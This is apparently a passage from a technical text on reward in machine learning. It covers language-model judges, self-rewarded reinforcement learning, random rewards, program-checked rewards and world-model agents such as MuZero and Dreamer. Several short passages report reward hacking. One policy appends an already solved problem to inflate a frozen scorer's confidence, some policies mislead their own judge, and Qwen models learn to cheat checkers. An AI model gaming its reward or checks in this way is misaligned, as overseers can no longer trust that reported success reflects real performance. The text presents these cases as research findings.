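The DPO experiments used GPT-4 as a judge, a language model that receives a prompt, one or more answers and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Developers also use judges to provide rewards for training, and the generative reward models described earlier are judges that write a critique before giving a verdict. The instructions may be a rubric (a list of criteria to check) or a longer statement of principles. For example, in 2022 Anthropic had a language model label answers for harmlessness according to written criteria and used those labels in place of human ones.

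The instructions given to GPT-4 as a judge can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues first asked it which summary better covered the important points of a post, and found that it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They then also asked it which summary was more concise. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time with the first wording and 54% with the second. Human judges preferred them 58% of the time.

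A judge comes closer to having a goal slot than a reward head does, because developers can replace its instructions without changing any weights. But the judge relies on what it learned in training to work out what the instructions mean for each answer. Suppose a rubric asks for safe medical advice. A judge that learns that two drugs are dangerous together will give a lower score to an answer that recommends both, under the same rubric. The policy then receives a different reward for the same text, although one can say, as with the battery charger, that the reward for advice with a given effect on the patient has stayed fixed.

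A text that relies more on reasons leaves more for the judge to work out. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. The new version keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model can often apply a firm rule by recognising a type of request, but to apply an explanation to a new case, it needs to know about the world and what people mean by words such as "honest" or "harm".

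He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that the same instructions can work with one judge and fail with another. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged its own solutions, and its verdicts were the reward. The team tried two wordings of the instructions on two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and succeeded with both wordings, while the version with only pretraining succeeded with just one.

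Base models can apply a surprising amount of moral vocabulary without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models on short scenarios, each with a claim such as "What I did was clearly wrong". An algorithm searched for a set of true-or-false labels that did not contradict one another and that let the model predict each label from the rest. For every model, these labels matched those of crowd workers on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday judgements. The smallest Llama model did barely better than chance when asked directly. Models fine-tuned on their own labels roughly matched or slightly beat models fine-tuned on human labels.

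The method did much worse on utilitarian comparisons, with about 60% accuracy for two of the smaller models. Its accuracy measures only agreement with particular groups of people, and the models may have seen some of the scenarios in pretraining because they come from public Reddit posts. Still, the result suggests that when a constitution uses the word "wrong", a pretrained judge already encodes fairly detailed information about what people apply it to.

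### Confidence and agreement as reward

Some methods also do without a judge's instructions and reward a model for confidence in its answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the reward. At each position in an answer, the model gives a probability p_j to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average of −log(V × p_j) over all vocabulary tokens and all positions in the answer. For a single position and a vocabulary of four tokens, it is 0 when all four are equally likely, 0.43 for the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 2.08 for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01).

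Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 maths problems without showing them the solutions. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table compares self-certainty with two other rewards for the 3-billion-weight model. It gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, followed by two programming tests.

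| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better in programming, although the training problems contained no programming. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts.

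Majority voting is another way to derive a reward from the model's own output. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, took the most common answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest. The model trained on the test questions without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

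At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and out of ten attempts three give 8, one gives 12 and the other six all give different wrong answers. The majority label is 8, which is wrong, but the six scattered answers still correctly receive 0, so six of the ten rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues offer this to explain why training works with bad labels. This explanation seems incomplete, because on such a question every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and the only correct answer gets 0.

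### How self-rewarded training fails

When a majority vote sets the reward for a question, with 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, the closed-form optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). If β = 1 and the model gives that answer 40% of the time, one full round of optimisation raises this to 64%, the next to 83% and the next to 93%. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, the policy ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is correct, an effect they call sharpening.

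Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model on single problems with a reward for confidence, and in 22 of 25 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference for a right or wrong answer. On about 17,000 problems, training with majority votes at first did as well as training with correct answers. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Four other self-generated rewards also failed in the end:

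- Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers the product.
- Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty failed more gradually, much like majority voting.

Even with the most stable settings the team could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

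Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. This helps explain Zuo and colleagues' good results, since their test sets were small. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse happens because sharpening one answer also shifts the model's answers to other questions, and with enough problems these shifts add up. The paper also finds that models that are confident at the outset don't collapse.

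The same spillover can help. He et al. picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, trained a model on them, and still saw gains on two other sets of competition problems. The training did not teach the model anything true about the 32 problems, so it must have brought out abilities the model already had.

Wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) removed the wrong majority labels from training and performance stayed stable, but this required knowing the correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a systematic error in the majority answer is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision. More samples only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time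 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, and this outside evidence can overrule a popular wrong answer.

In these methods, the reward for a given answer changes with almost everything the policy learns, so stability under learning fails completely. Engineers chose the rule "reward confidence", and it stays the same during training, but it contains nothing about mathematics, so which answers it rewards depends entirely on the network.

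Freezing the scorer doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a fixed copy of the original model, which makes the reward external in Sutton and Barto's sense. After about 100 steps, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. The fixed copy assigned high confidence to this extra text and gave it a high score, and accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, training remained stable when the scorer changed along with the policy, though He and colleagues' longer runs suggest that updating the scorer only delays the decline.

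### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows how much each reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from its starting value of 49.4%.

| An answer receives a reward of 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
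| it matches a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a result in the required box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss gave a Qwen model nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. OLMo2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random rewards did not help Llama 3.1 8B either. Shao and colleagues also found that Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method often failed outside the Qwen family. This conflicts with the gains that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama and other models, though the two teams used different settings.

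The result is puzzling because a coin toss gives every answer the same expected reward. In the closed form, a constant reward cancels against Z(x), so the optimal policy is the starting model. Any systematic improvement must therefore come from the training algorithm and the network.

Shao and colleagues found a clue in the Qwen model's use of code. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run any. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%, so encouraging code helps only a model that has learned to use it well.

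Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to favour code to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move between two rounds of sampling. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.02 can fall to 0.016 or rise to 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 can fall only to 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. The limit therefore restrains decreases for common tokens but not increases, so random rewards tend to make common habits more common. When the team switched clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, although individual runs still went up or down by chance.

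Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this account, since spurious rewards helped much less on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is too weak to carry a useful signal, and that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

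*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selected mixture with more task-focused text. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. On answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the rewarded answers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. The arithmetic problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain all of it either.

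The input also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Results varied greatly between runs, so these figures call for some caution. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

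The mechanisms are still debated, but the experiments consistently show that the starting network can determine what a model learns from a reward. They also show that inferring goals from a trained policy can be misleading. If one computed β log(π/ρ) for the Qwen model after training on coin-toss rewards, the implicit reward would favour solutions written in code, although the actual reward did not. The closed form recovers the training reward only if training has reached the optimum.

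### Rewards computed by programs

For some tasks an ordinary program can calculate the reward. It may compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, run code against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a checker such as Lean. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program can test a proposed formula for a difficult integral numerically at a few points, and Lean can take seconds to check a proof that may have taken a mathematician years to find.

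He and colleagues expect such rewards to support longer training than self-generated ones, because a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the policy improves. The reward is also independent in several of the earlier senses, since it is a separate argument, comes from outside, and gives the same answer the same score whatever the policy has learned. Self-judgement on the Countdown puzzle is a less clear case. He and colleagues class it with the external methods because checking a sum is easy, but the model still produced the verdicts. These were often wrong at first, as the policy found answers that misled its own judge, but reward accuracy later recovered to above 50%.

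A program checks only what somebody has specified. If a coding task has three unit tests, a solution that stores the three expected outputs earns full reward. Formal proofs have a similar weakness when the original problem has to be translated into formal language. He and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on millions of automatically translated problems. The proof checker Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If a language model does the translating, its knowledge again helps determine what earns a reward.

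What the policy already knows also affects whether it finds errors in the checker that it can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy cannot exploit an error if it is too weak to produce an answer that triggers it. In one study it reviews, Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. This is compatible with the classical picture, in which reward is fixed but the best available behaviour depends on what the agent knows and can do.

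## Reward predictors in planning agents: MuZero and Dreamer

An ordinary program computes the score in an Atari game, so this reward is as external as a proof checker's output. But an agent that plans ahead also has to estimate the rewards of moves it is considering. It needs a world model to predict what will happen next and a reward predictor to estimate the reward the environment would give there. For the corridor, an engineer can write down T and R. An agent that sees only screen images has to learn both, usually within one network, and its training determines how much each depends on the other.

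A reward predictor's task is in one respect easier than that of a chatbot's reward model, because the environment gives a definite number at each step and the predictor only has to match it. Human comparisons determine a chatbot's reward scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

### One decision by MuZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess, shogi and Go by searching through possible continuations with the exact rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which searches in much the same way but has to learn its own substitute for the rules. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

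- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o), turns recent observations o, such as the last 32 screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. (Earlier, h stood for a representation. Here it is the function that produces one.)
- The dynamics function, (r, s′) = g(s, a), takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(s), returns a probability for each action, called the policy prior, and an estimate v of the return from that state.

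Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of hidden states that starts from s⁰. It adds one state at a time, and each addition is called a simulation. A simulation moves down the existing tree, at each state taking the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(s, a) is the average return the search has found for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25. The search therefore favours actions that have done well, but also tries rarely tried actions to which the policy prior gives a high probability. When the search leaves the known tree, g supplies a reward and a new hidden state, and f supplies a policy prior and a value. The search then adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the last state and updates the averages.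 After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero chooses among the real actions according to how often the search tried each one.

Suppose MuZero is in the middle cell of the corridor, with the reward on the left and a discount factor of 0.9. It predicts rewards correctly, but its value estimates are still poor, at 6 for the left cell and 6.5 for the right, where the true values are 10 and 8.1. Four simulations might go like this:

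| Simulation | Imagined moves | Predicted return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | left | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.40 |
| 2 | right | 0 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85 |
| 3 | left, left | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.76 |
| 4 | right, right | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 6.5 = 5.27 |

After two simulations, going right looks better. After four, left is slightly ahead, with an average of 5.58 against 5.56 for right, because the search has reached a predicted reward of 1 that outweighs the error in the values.

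MuZero does all of this without using the real corridor. Inside the search tree, it has no list of legal moves and no signal that a game has ended. The network learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

### One training step

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on short stretches of them. Suppose one stretch begins in the right cell and the agent moved left five times. The rewards it observed were 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Training applies h to the first observation only. It then applies g five times, using the actions the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what followed. The loss is

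Σ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + a small penalty on large weights,

where the sum runs over the steps k up to K = 5 and each ℓ measures an error:

- The reward prediction rₖ should match uₖ, the reward the agent actually observed.
- The value vₖ should match zₖ. In Atari this is the discounted sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate for the state after them.
- The policy prior pₖ should match πₖ, the shares of simulations that the search gave to each action.

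Gradient descent adjusts h, g and f together. If the reward prediction for the fifth step is wrong, the correction passes back through five applications of g and into h, so reward prediction errors change what the network extracts from the screen.

No term in MuZero's loss requires the hidden state to match the true state of the environment. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the screen, and the state that g predicts doesn't have to equal the one that h would compute from the next real observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the agent as free to invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

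The reward targets, however, come from the environment. A network that predicted a reward of 1 everywhere would have a higher loss in the right cell, where the agent observed 0. Learning changes MuZero's prediction of the reward but not the reward function.

For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward term out of MuZero's training loss because the only reward is the final result. The value function learns to predict that result directly, and winning enters training only through the value targets. A MuZero that plays Go therefore has no trained reward predictor, even though the rules of Go still define a separate R.

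MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where R2D2 averaged about 2,000 points. Until an agent finds a reward, its reward targets are all zero, and its value targets soon are too. A hidden state that is identical for every screen would fit these targets perfectly. This probably contributed to the score of 0, as did the difficulty of finding the first reward.

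### Value equivalence and the colour of a wall

Christopher Grimm and others developed the theory of value equivalence, which describes the goal of MuZero's training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) calls one version proper value equivalence. A model meets this standard for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment, even if the model differs from the environment in every other way. Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the value-equivalence error, so reducing the loss to zero would make the model value-equivalent.

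Value equivalence depends on the reward function because the value of a policy does, so a model that is perfect for one reward function can be useless for another.

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, one with red walls and one with blue. Pulling the lever in either room gives a reward of 1, and the doors of both rooms lead to the same places. Any series of actions therefore earns the same rewards from either room, so the two rooms have the same reward and value targets and the same best policy. If h maps both rooms to the hidden state (1, 0), the loss is no higher than if h had mapped them to different states.

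Now the designer changes the reward to 1 for each step in the red room and 0 for each step in the blue one, freezes h and g, and trains a new output to predict the new reward. The screen shows the colour, but the hidden state is the same for both rooms, so the output must be the same number for both. If the agent spends equal time in each, the best number is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25 that more data can't reduce. The search therefore can't favour the red room.

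This is the same problem the corridor planner had with the lamp, except that the engineer had left the lamp out of the states, whereas here the old reward made it harmless to leave out the colour. That reward therefore helped to determine which later rewards the frozen model can represent. Not every reward can be combined with such a model, which matters to anyone who hopes to change the reward while keeping the world model fixed.

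The example shows only what the loss permits. A network with random initial weights will usually give red and blue rooms different hidden states, and the loss does not particularly favour merging them. If colour had mattered even indirectly, for instance because only the red room led to a better lever, merging the rooms would have raised the loss. h can also learn to extract the colour later if the designer continues to train it on the new reward.

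### What the hidden states contain

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) suggests that value does organise the hidden states to some extent. It describes an agent for MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent's hidden state had only four numbers. At the start of training, the network mapped all positions of the car to nearly the same place, and later it placed states with similar values close together. In this game, however, states with similar values are also only a few moves apart, so the plots can't show whether the network groups states by value or by the number of moves between them.

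Other researchers have forced MuZero to keep more information. They add a decoder, a network that tries to redraw the observation from the hidden state, and add its error to the loss. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), this made the model more faithful but left performance relatively unchanged. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found much the same in five games:

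| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go (9 × 9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | points | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | points | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | points | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder drew the stones of familiar Go positions accurately. In Atari it got most outlines right but often blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and left out the ball in Breakout. The pictures became worse in every game after g had run for many steps without a new observation, especially beyond the five used in training.

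Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the model, so these pictures don't show what an ordinary MuZero would keep. A bad picture also doesn't prove that the information is missing. An agent could hardly score 359 points in Breakout without some information about the ball, but the ball covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. The scores suggest that MuZero can keep much information about how the world looks without playing worse, and that it doesn't need that information to play well.

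### Where MuZero's model is accurate

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero learns a value-equivalent model. They compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the discounted reward those actions earned in the real environment. Their test environments included Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft.

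| Environment | Agents trained | Training steps | Longest forecast tested | Search with no policy prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | 10 steps | works to some degree |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | 10 steps | fails |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | 5 steps | fails |

Forecasts for the agent's own policy were nearly perfect over a few steps, but their errors grew steadily with forecast length. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that gathered their training data.

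The models were less accurate for other policies. From each sampled state, He and colleagues ranked every action sequence of a fixed length by how likely the agent was to take it. Cart Pole, with two actions and eight steps, has 256 such sequences. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. The team also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

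The model's errors limit what planning can achieve. If a model wrongly predicts that an excellent policy is mediocre, searching longer won't show that it is excellent. He et al. replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, then ran the search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search failed in two of the three environments, although the same search worked with the exact rules. With the prior and enough simulations, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than with the exact rules, but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search to familiar actions, where the model's predictions are more reliable.

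Removing the value estimates makes the test harsher than normal play, and the three environments are small. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, with its value estimates and prior in place, MuZero did as well as a search with a perfect simulator, even when given a hundred times the thinking time used in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations.

The results show a second way in which reward shapes MuZero's knowledge. Besides determining which differences between situations affect the loss, reward determines which policy the agent follows, and so which parts of the world it sees often enough to predict well. An agent with a different reward would have visited other parts of the world and learned to predict those accurately.

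### DreamerV3

The Dreamer agents learn mainly from observations. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, present the third version, DreamerV3. At each step, an encoder combines the new observation with a running memory to produce the agent's state. From this state, separate heads do three things:

- A decoder reconstructs the observation, for example the screen image.
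- A reward predictor forecasts the reward.
- A third head forecasts whether the episode will continue.

Another part predicts the next state from the memory alone, before the agent sees the next observation. The world model's loss adds up the errors of all these parts, so reward affects what the model learns in Dreamer too. But the reward is a single number, while even a small 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288.

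In the two-room example, the decoder has to reconstruct the colour of the walls, so the state must include it, and a reward for red walls could later use it. The state can still be an incomplete record of the world, because leaving out a tiny object adds little to the reconstruction error, however important that object might be for some reward. This is true of both Dreamer's decoder and the one Guei and colleagues added to MuZero.

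The reward predictor is a small network with one hidden layer. It assigns a probability to each of a range of possible rewards, spaced symmetrically around zero, and its forecast is their probability-weighted average. Hafner and colleagues set its output weights to zero at the start because they had noticed that random initial weights could produce large imaginary rewards and delay learning. With the output weights at zero, every possible reward is equally likely, so the forecast is exactly 0 in every state until training on observed rewards changes the weights.

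DreamerV3 trains a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, and the actor then chooses actions without search. In these sequences, the world model supplies the states and the reward predictor supplies the rewards. The actor therefore trains on predicted rewards, although the predictor itself learns from real rewards in the environment. If the predictor gives an imagined situation too much reward, the actor learns to seek it out, and the error lasts until the agent reaches that situation and the predictor is corrected with the real reward.

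### Blocking the gradients

Blocking the gradients from a prediction head to the state tests whether that head's loss shapes the state. The head still takes the state as input and learns from its own errors, but those errors no longer change the encoder or the memory. This resembles training a reward head on a frozen language model, except that the rest of the network keeps learning from the other losses.

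Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals Dreamer depends on, using 14 varied tasks. In one version of the agent, they blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction from reaching the learned state. In another, they blocked the gradients from reconstruction. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. They contrast this with earlier algorithms, including MuZero, which usually rely only on signals from the task. Dreamer's reward predictor can therefore work largely with information that the network learned for another purpose. By default, though, the predictor's gradients also reach the state, so the separation in DreamerV3 is only partial.

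In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) report results for one game, Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Its score gives extra weight to unlocking new achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. Their agent predicts an embedding of the next image, a list of numbers that another part of the network computes from that image, and has no decoder. They also tested MuDreamer, an agent inspired by MuZero that learns by predicting its own actions and the value.

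| What shapes the state, besides Dreamer's other losses | Crafter score |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstructing images (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Predicting embeddings (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| Predicting embeddings, with reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| Predicting actions and values (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Neither images nor embeddings | 3.2% |

Removing reward gradients lowered the score by 3.5 points, whereas removing the prediction of embeddings lowered it by 13. The version in the last row still predicted rewards and, in Dreamer's usual way, its own next state, but these two predictions were not nearly enough. Rewards in Crafter are rare, so they provide few corrections from which to learn what a tree or a zombie looks like. Dreamer-CDP compares less favourably on total reward, collecting 9.8 per episode to DreamerV3's 11.7.

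Two other agents from 2026 also work without a decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes only how DreamerV3 learns its state. It aligns the state with an embedding of the current image and discourages redundancy among the numbers in it. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes NE-Dreamer, which predicts the next embedding from the history so far. It did better than competing agents at tasks that require memory and navigation, and about as well at controlling simulated bodies. A planning agent can therefore learn a good state from observations without reconstructing them. But an embedding can omit the colour of the walls, which a reconstructed image has to include, so removing the decoder may also remove some of Dreamer's protection against the two-room problem.

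### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 learns about the world and the reward at the same time. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, separate the two in time. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without ever acting in the game during training. It has 2 billion weights and trains in three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video images, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict how the compressed video continues after given mouse and keyboard actions. This phase uses no rewards.
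2. The developers add extra inputs called agent tokens, which tell the network which of 20 tasks to pursue, such as obtaining a particular item. Small heads on these tokens learn to predict the players' actions and the reward, which is 1 when the recording shows success at the task and 0 otherwise. Video prediction continues alongside.
3. The developers freeze the transformer. The policy and a new value head train on imagined play, with the reward head providing the rewards.

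The agent tokens can attend to everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can attend to them. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial because the world model's predictions should depend on the agent's actions, not on its task. Without the restriction, the network could learn from the recordings that players tasked with finding diamonds tend to find them, and then predict diamonds regardless of what the agent did.

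The choice of training data guards against the same error. Half of the training sequences are drawn at random from the recordings, and the other half show somebody succeeding at a task. The policy learns to imitate only the successful half, while video prediction trains only on the random half to avoid over-optimistic forecasts.

Of the agents described here, Dreamer 4 comes closest to having a goal slot, because a user can change the task input without changing the world model's forecast for any given action. But the weights aren't fully separate, since the reward loss in the second training phase also adjusts the transformer that predicts the video. Continued video training limits the effect of this but doesn't rule it out. The slot also accepts only the 20 tasks for which the developers had labelled rewards.

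In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. The features from video prediction also worked better than Gemma's when both kinds of network only imitated the players, so knowledge acquired without reward was useful for choosing actions.

Dreamer 4 never plays the real game during training, so no new experience corrects a mistaken reward prediction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report on the project page that the reward head recognises success accurately even in imagined scenes, and they show two tasks as examples. The third phase also penalises the policy for moving away from the one that imitated human players. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this should help by keeping the policy near situations the reward head was trained on.

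### Opposite directions of dependence

Reward shapes what MuZero learns about its environment, because its hidden state contains whatever helps to predict rewards, values and the actions that the search chooses. Dreamer instead learns about its environment mostly by predicting observations, and a small head predicts reward from the resulting representation.

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* comes close to measuring the difference, using a simulated jet engine whose true condition is known. The engine wears out slowly, and dust and deposits build up on its parts and mask the wear. The agent can clear the deposits through maintenance. An encoder trained on reward with PPO, a model-free algorithm, tracked the deposits, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict its own representations of the sensor readings recovered the wear better but did not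 track the deposits.

Like the colour of the walls, the wear is information that training on reward did not push the network to keep. But the experiment also shows that an encoder trained on observations can discard information, in this case about deposits. If a designer later rewarded an agent for keeping the engine clean, that encoder might be a worse starting point than one trained on reward. The study's recommended method is to train an encoder on observations, freeze it and then train a policy on top with PPO. This earned as much of the original reward as training everything on reward. That is a little surprising for an encoder that ignores deposits, so perhaps enough information about them remained for the policy to use.

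Even if reward gradients are blocked, reward still influences what DreamerV3 learns, because the agent learns from its own experience and reward affects where it goes, as in MuZero. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, removed this influence too. Their Dreamer agents explored without pursuing a task, under 24 substitutes for the task reward. The most successful family was curiosity, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly or with high uncertainty. A separate reward predictor, actor and critic learned the task from the same experience, but gradients from the task reward never reached the world model.

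On 25 tasks with simulated bodies, where the agents received joint positions instead of images, many of the exploration methods did as well as an agent that had trained on the task from the start. On Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best method reached 51% of such an agent's performance. Reconstructing images generally worked better there than the methods of R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer.

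The missing half could be due to the blocked gradients or to the different experience. Hauri and Zenke's agent lost only about a fifth of its score when they blocked its reward gradients but let it keep pursuing the task, which suggests that experience matters more. In Crafter, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine stone. An agent that doesn't pursue these achievements may therefore seldom see the later ones, leaving its world model little data to learn them from.

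## Two tests: changing the reward and changing the knowledge

If goals are independent of knowledge, an engineer can replace either one and keep the other. Researchers have tried both, in one case by accident. Giving an existing network a new reward tests whether goals and knowledge can be combined freely. Letting a network learn while the reward's weights stay fixed tests whether the goal remains stable as knowledge changes.

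### A reward with its sign reversed

The accident happened while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy got the highest reward for the continuations that the reward model scored lowest. A reversed reward usually produces incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. In the closed form, the target of training became ρ × exp(−r/β) instead of ρ × exp(r/β), with ρ unchanged.

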